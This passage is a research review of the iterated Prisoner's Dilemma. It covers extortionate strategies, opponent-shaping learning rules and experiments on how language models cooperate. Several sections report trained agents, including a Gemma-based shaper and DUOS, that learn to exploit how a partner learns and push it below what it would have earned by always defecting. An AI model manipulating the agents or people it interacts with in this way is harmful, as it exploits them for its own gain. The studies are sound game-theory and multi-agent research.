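The naive learner's smaller share has a precise counterpart in game theory. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only one round can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies zero-determinant strategies. An extortionate one enforces

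(extorter's score − P) = χ × (partner's score − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With Axelrod's payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after mutual cooperation;
- 1/2 after cooperating with a defector;
- 7/26 after defecting on a cooperator;
- 0 after mutual defection.

If the partner always defects, both players get 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, the partner gets about 1.91 and the extorter about 3.73, gains of 0.91 and 2.73 over mutual defection. The partner's best reply is to cooperate and accept the unequal split. Press and Dyson add that a partner who understands what the extorter is doing can do better by refusing, as in an ultimatum game.

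*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the extortion strategy becomes tit-for-tat when χ = 1. Both strategies make cooperation the partner's best reply, but they divide the gains differently. Axelrod's advice not to be envious rules out values of χ above 1.

Extorters do badly with each other, because the equation can hold in both directions only if both score P. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that they are therefore unstable in evolving populations. Even recognising one another would help them only until their opponents adapted. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, an extortionate program scored higher against human participants than a generous one did if the game was long enough and the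 participants knew they were playing a computer.

### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

If shaping a naive learner leads to extortion, it is puzzling that two LOLA agents cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain this using "learning-aware" agents, which maximise their total reward over many episodes while the partner keeps learning between episodes.

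Even when these agents started out always defecting, they learned to extort naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues then had two of these extorters play each other. Cooperating is the best reply to extortion, so each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

Learning-aware agents learned to cooperate only when they trained with both naive agents and other learning-aware agents. The naive agents gave them a reason to move from defection to extortion, and the other learning-aware agents then gave them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. When the pool contained only learning-aware agents, they all kept defecting. They never saw a partner learn between episodes, so they had no evidence that reciprocating could change a partner's later behaviour.

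The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate with each other only when they look a short way ahead. Each agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the partner, which is also a shaper, and the two agents cooperate. Over many steps, the simulated learner comes to resemble the partner less, and only the incentive to extort is left. With 20 look-ahead steps, both agents scored poorly because each tried to extort the other, and a fresh naive learner trained against one of them gave in to the extortion.

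Meulemans and colleagues also devised a learning rule, COALA-PG, that requires neither the partner's parameters nor second derivatives. They tested it in a two-player version of Cleanup in which players can freeze each other with a beam. Agents trained with COALA-PG in a mixed pool divided the cleaning more fairly and fired the beam less than agents trained with earlier methods. COALA-PG agents trained only with naive partners left most of the cleaning to them, but those partners still earned more than naive partners paired with agents from the earlier methods.

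### Partners that adapt within a single game

Weis and colleagues asked whether the separate naive learners are needed. Their agents are sequence models, the type of neural network behind language models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round games with another learning agent and half with a randomly drawn fixed strategy that depended only on the previous round, without being told which kind of partner it had. Under two different training algorithms, one of them a standard method, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

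Cooperation collapsed into defection in two variants of the experiment. In one, the agents trained only with each other. In the other, they still played against the mixed pool, but were told at the start of each game who their partner was. In both cases, the agents no longer needed to use a partner's moves to work out how to respond.

Weis and colleagues then tested the mechanism step by step. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best reply to each of them within a game. When they froze this agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort it. Two such extorters moved towards cooperation when trained against each other. An agent that adapts during a game can be exploited in the same way as a naive learner, so one agent can play both roles in Meulemans and colleagues' account.

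### A learning rule found by search

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used automated search to find the learning rule itself. In their method, DUOS, a neural network uses the agent's own record and payoffs after each 20-round match to adjust its probability of cooperating in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training was against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and the rest against agents that always cooperated or always defected. Later rounds of training added opponents trained to exploit DUOS.

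In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all the matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.90. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the naive learner's cooperation fell to 14.1% of rounds by the end. DUOS had kept its partner cooperating by continually changing its policy, whereas tit-for-tat encourages cooperation with a fixed rule.

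Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% by the end. But when Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against copies of itself, they credited both players with the average of their two returns. The training therefore directly rewarded cooperation between copies, which makes these results weaker evidence for cooperation out of self-interest than they seem.

DUOS also won a tournament of nine learning methods, averaging 2.18 points a round, although it lost six of its eight pairings. Lee and colleagues compare this to tit-for-tat's victory in Axelrod's tournaments, but tit-for-tat earned its score mostly through mutual cooperation, while DUOS got by far its highest score by exploiting the naive learner. Without that pairing, its lead over the runner-up, a version of LOLA, shrinks from 0.22 points to 0.10.

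In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five and did not shape its partners. The version used for this game could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the rival methods before using them. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with its published settings and in none with the settings in its released code. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG learned to exploit naive learners but did not learn to cooperate in a mixed pool. COALA-PG has no official code, so the fault may lie in the reconstruction. Weis and colleagues' experiment supports the mixed-pool account, but Meulemans is also one of its authors, so the support is not fully independent.

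### Shaping a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Two naive learners playing each other ended up both defecting and earned 1.00 point a round each. Against a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then sharply less, then just enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally hardly at all. A learner that had the extra information but updated after every game did not get this result.

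This partner, like the one that faced DUOS, did worse than a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, who always gets at least the punishment payoff of 1. Both learners would have earned more by always defecting. The shapers exploited how their partners learned, while Axelrod's reciprocity, and even extortion, works by making cooperation the partner's best choice.

Shaping helped both models when their interests were closer together. In a Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag together is best for both but risky for a player who tries it alone, 90% of runs with two naive learners settled on the safe, inferior outcome. Players averaged 1.30 points each, which rose to 3.96 with a shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff. Both models then cooperated, and the partner averaged 2.86 points. Rewarding the shaper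 with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only this one small model, and each move was a single token. The models could not make promises, threaten each other or negotiate.

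## Language models playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, from 2023

A large language model can play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma without any training on the game. The experimenter writes a prompt that contains the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far, and asks for the next move. The model replies with a move, a program adds the result to the prompt, and the process repeats. The model's weights don't change during the game, so it can adapt to its partner only through the text in the prompt.

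In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play short repeated games against each other and against simple strategies. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), reviewing the literature in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, report that GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after a single defection. It would resume cooperating if the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that moved at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and seldom retaliated if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited every opponent except one that always cooperated.

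A language model that cooperates may do so by default. If it cooperates for the reasons Axelrod gave, it should cooperate less when the players are unlikely to meet again, and its moves should depend on its partner's earlier moves.

### Short games and known endings

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models this chance. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, and the models made almost 32,000 decisions in total. Most tournaments began with 24 players, consisting of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored above average gained copies and the others lost them.

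These are the cooperation rates of the two newer models in three of the tournaments:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threat of punishment can sustain steady cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. That chance was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25 in these tournaments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating at 0.25, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 players to 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the population figures could have been different, but a gap of more than 90 points in cooperation is hard to attribute to chance.

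Newer models don't all respond as Gemini did to the chance that the game will end. Pal and colleagues asked five models for their next move after each possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per outcome, and set the chance of the game ending after each round at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. As the chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less on the first move and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after mutual defection and after exploiting its partner. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change their play. Llama lost nothing by this, because it played grim, which remains an equilibrium until the chance of ending exceeds 50%.

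A known final round is a simpler test, because defecting in it pays whatever the partner does. When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. The other four cooperated to the end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, also announced the length of ten-round games, and found sharp differences between models:

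| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |

In comparable experiments, 10 to 20% of people cooperate in the final round. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that the model may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

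Recent models play a repeated game differently from a single one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. All six always defected when a game was played only once. Cooperation emerged when models played repeatedly with the same partner, but it dropped drastically when partners changed every round, even though the models could see each new partner's record. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by self-interest. These results are close to what Axelrod's theory predicts for selfish players, though a known record should in principle support cooperation too.

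People also react to changing partners. In the human data that Gao and Raffo (2026) used in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, participants cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Gao and Raffo gave five small open models the same payoffs, prompted each to act as a human with limited ability to calculate, and ran it only once per condition, for 100 rounds. None showed a comparable drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, which looks more like unconditional cooperation than reciprocity. Phi Mini MoE went from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with shuffled ones.

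### Reciprocity or habit

Two players who always cooperate leave the same record as two who play tit-for-tat. To tell them apart, one has to see what a player does after a defection, which is what Pal and colleagues' method reveals. They called the two moves L and R and didn't name the game. In their first experiment, which said only that the game would last several rounds, all five models kept cooperating after mutual cooperation but differed after a defection:

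| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting its partner | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | grim |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | generous tit-for-tat |

All five therefore reciprocate in some form. Forgiver defects only after being exploited, so unlike tit-for-tat it offers cooperation again after mutual defection. This makes it easy to exploit. A constant defector alternately earns 5 and 1 points against it, an average of 3, the same as steady cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, constant defection has the higher expected score if there is any chance of the game ending after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 nonetheless kept to Forgiver whatever the chance of the game ending,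 and it won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated among the five models' strategies, including self-play. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the mix of opponents helped the winner, in this case because none of Claude's rivals in the first experiment was a constant defector.

Affonso measured reciprocity in actual play, by how often a model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected:

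| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three clearly reciprocate, and GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Affonso classes Gemini 3 Flash as a grudge-holder because it almost never cooperates right after its partner defects, but tit-for-tat doesn't either. A grudge-holder would keep defecting after its partner had returned to cooperation, and these two rates don't measure that separately.

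Results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that such profiles should not be treated as fixed traits. The model reciprocated generously in Pal and colleagues' test, but in Affonso's it cooperated slightly more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso's test differed from theirs in that it pooled results from ten different games, sampled replies with more randomness, and told the models when each game would end.

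The amount of history in the prompt also affects cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play each other in four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. With no history, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 2.7% for Gemma 3 12B to 81.7% for Mistral 7B. With one round visible, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time. This is consistent with reciprocity, which depends on memory.

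A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The Prisoner's Dilemma was largely an exception, with five of the seven models staying at or very near 100% cooperation as the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1% to 20.6%, and Mistral 7B from 96.9% to 85.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the declines to occasional stray defections that provoke retaliation, both of which remain visible for many rounds. To test whether the prompt's content or its length was responsible, they replaced 78 of 80 visible rounds in another game, the Trust Game, with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, which points to the content. These models seem to get caught in retaliation because they can see too many old moves, whereas tit-for-tat responds only to the last one.

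In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) set models against 240 classical strategies, repeating each pairing 20 times. Games either lasted 50 announced rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies and were nice, provocable and generous.

This deserves little weight. The main text doesn't name the models, and it plots their success as matches won and points ahead of the opponent, measures on which tit-for-tat can never do well. One table gives the AI player an average payoff of 4.25 with a cooperation rate of 81.4%. That is impossible if the payoff is per round, because a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. Singh and colleagues also compared the models with ten people when an opponent changed strategy during a game, but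 the paper contradicts itself on whether the models or the people adapted faster.

### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso's study is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Average cooperation across ten of these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The ten were four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

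Affonso reports that cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Larger models did not follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%, so the developer is a poor predictor of how its next model will play.

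Large and small models are also hard to compare because they faced different opponents. The nine larger models met only fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing, while the 16 others also played each other. A reciprocator cooperates less when its partners defect more. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had defected in the previous round 28% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which averaged 39.8% cooperation. If Opus had kept its response rates but met as many defections as Haiku, it would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first instead of 68%, and the gap between the two models would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This correction is rough, because some of those defections were replies to the models' own moves, but it suggests that much of the difference came from the opponents.

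### The wording of the prompt

Adding one sentence can completely change a model's strategy, though this is not very surprising when the sentence is an instruction. When Pal and colleagues added "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defection. Adding "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally.

The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" is more revealing, because it only restates the goal that game theory assumes players have. Given this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected, even though defection is a poor way to collect points from a reciprocating partner over many rounds. Their cooperation under the neutral prompt was therefore probably not based on a calculation that cooperating would earn more points. But Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score, and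 Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini still cooperated in more than 85% of moves when games were long. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for reasons before each move, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for only a single letter. That may explain some of the difference, although the models also differed.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) measured how far a requested attitude shifts the strategies that models produce. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with each other 88.3% of the time, and its aggressive ones 0.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's neutral strategies cooperated 99.9% of the time, and its aggressive ones 41.3%. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models tested became more selfish when the payoffs made the dilemma harsher and more cooperative when they made it milder.

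### Have the models just read about Axelrod?

The main objection to all these experiments is that language models were trained on text that includes decades of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that seems to arrive at reciprocity through play may only be reproducing published accounts of tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments.

The most common precaution is to disguise the game by renaming the moves. Pal and colleagues used L and R, Affonso drew pairs of letters at random, and Gao and Raffo used blue and yellow. Renaming removes the familiar words but leaves the structure intact, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are a strong clue to which game it is. Pal and colleagues also tried less familiar payoffs, with 10 points for mutual cooperation and a varying temptation to defect. The models still mostly played recognisable reciprocal strategies when the temptation was small.

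Payne and Alloui-Cros rely more on games with unusual horizons. A model that merely recited tit-for-tat would open with cooperation however short the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't. It may still have drawn on its training data, since the literature on tit-for-tat also covers why cooperation fails when the future hardly matters, but applying that general principle to a new case would be more than recitation. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-4o mini, which cooperated almost constantly, as a model with a fixed habit would.

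The variety of play is also evidence against simple recitation. Tit-for-tat was presumably in the training data of all these models, yet none of the five in Pal and colleagues' neutral test played it exactly. This rules out a single memorised answer, but the strategies the models did play are also well known, so they could have selected from several memorised ones.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also examined the reasons models wrote before each move, using two language models to classify a random tenth of these reasons. In matches with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini models cooperated in 62.5% of moves when their reasons mentioned how long the game might last, and in 81.6% when they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning influences the decision. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a model already disposed to defect might mention the short horizon as a justification.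 GPT-4o mini could cite a 75% chance of ending and then cooperate to build trust.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence that written reasoning affects play by having their models answer without reasoning first. Long histories then usually reduced cooperation less. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B in a game other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 80 rounds visible, it cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first.
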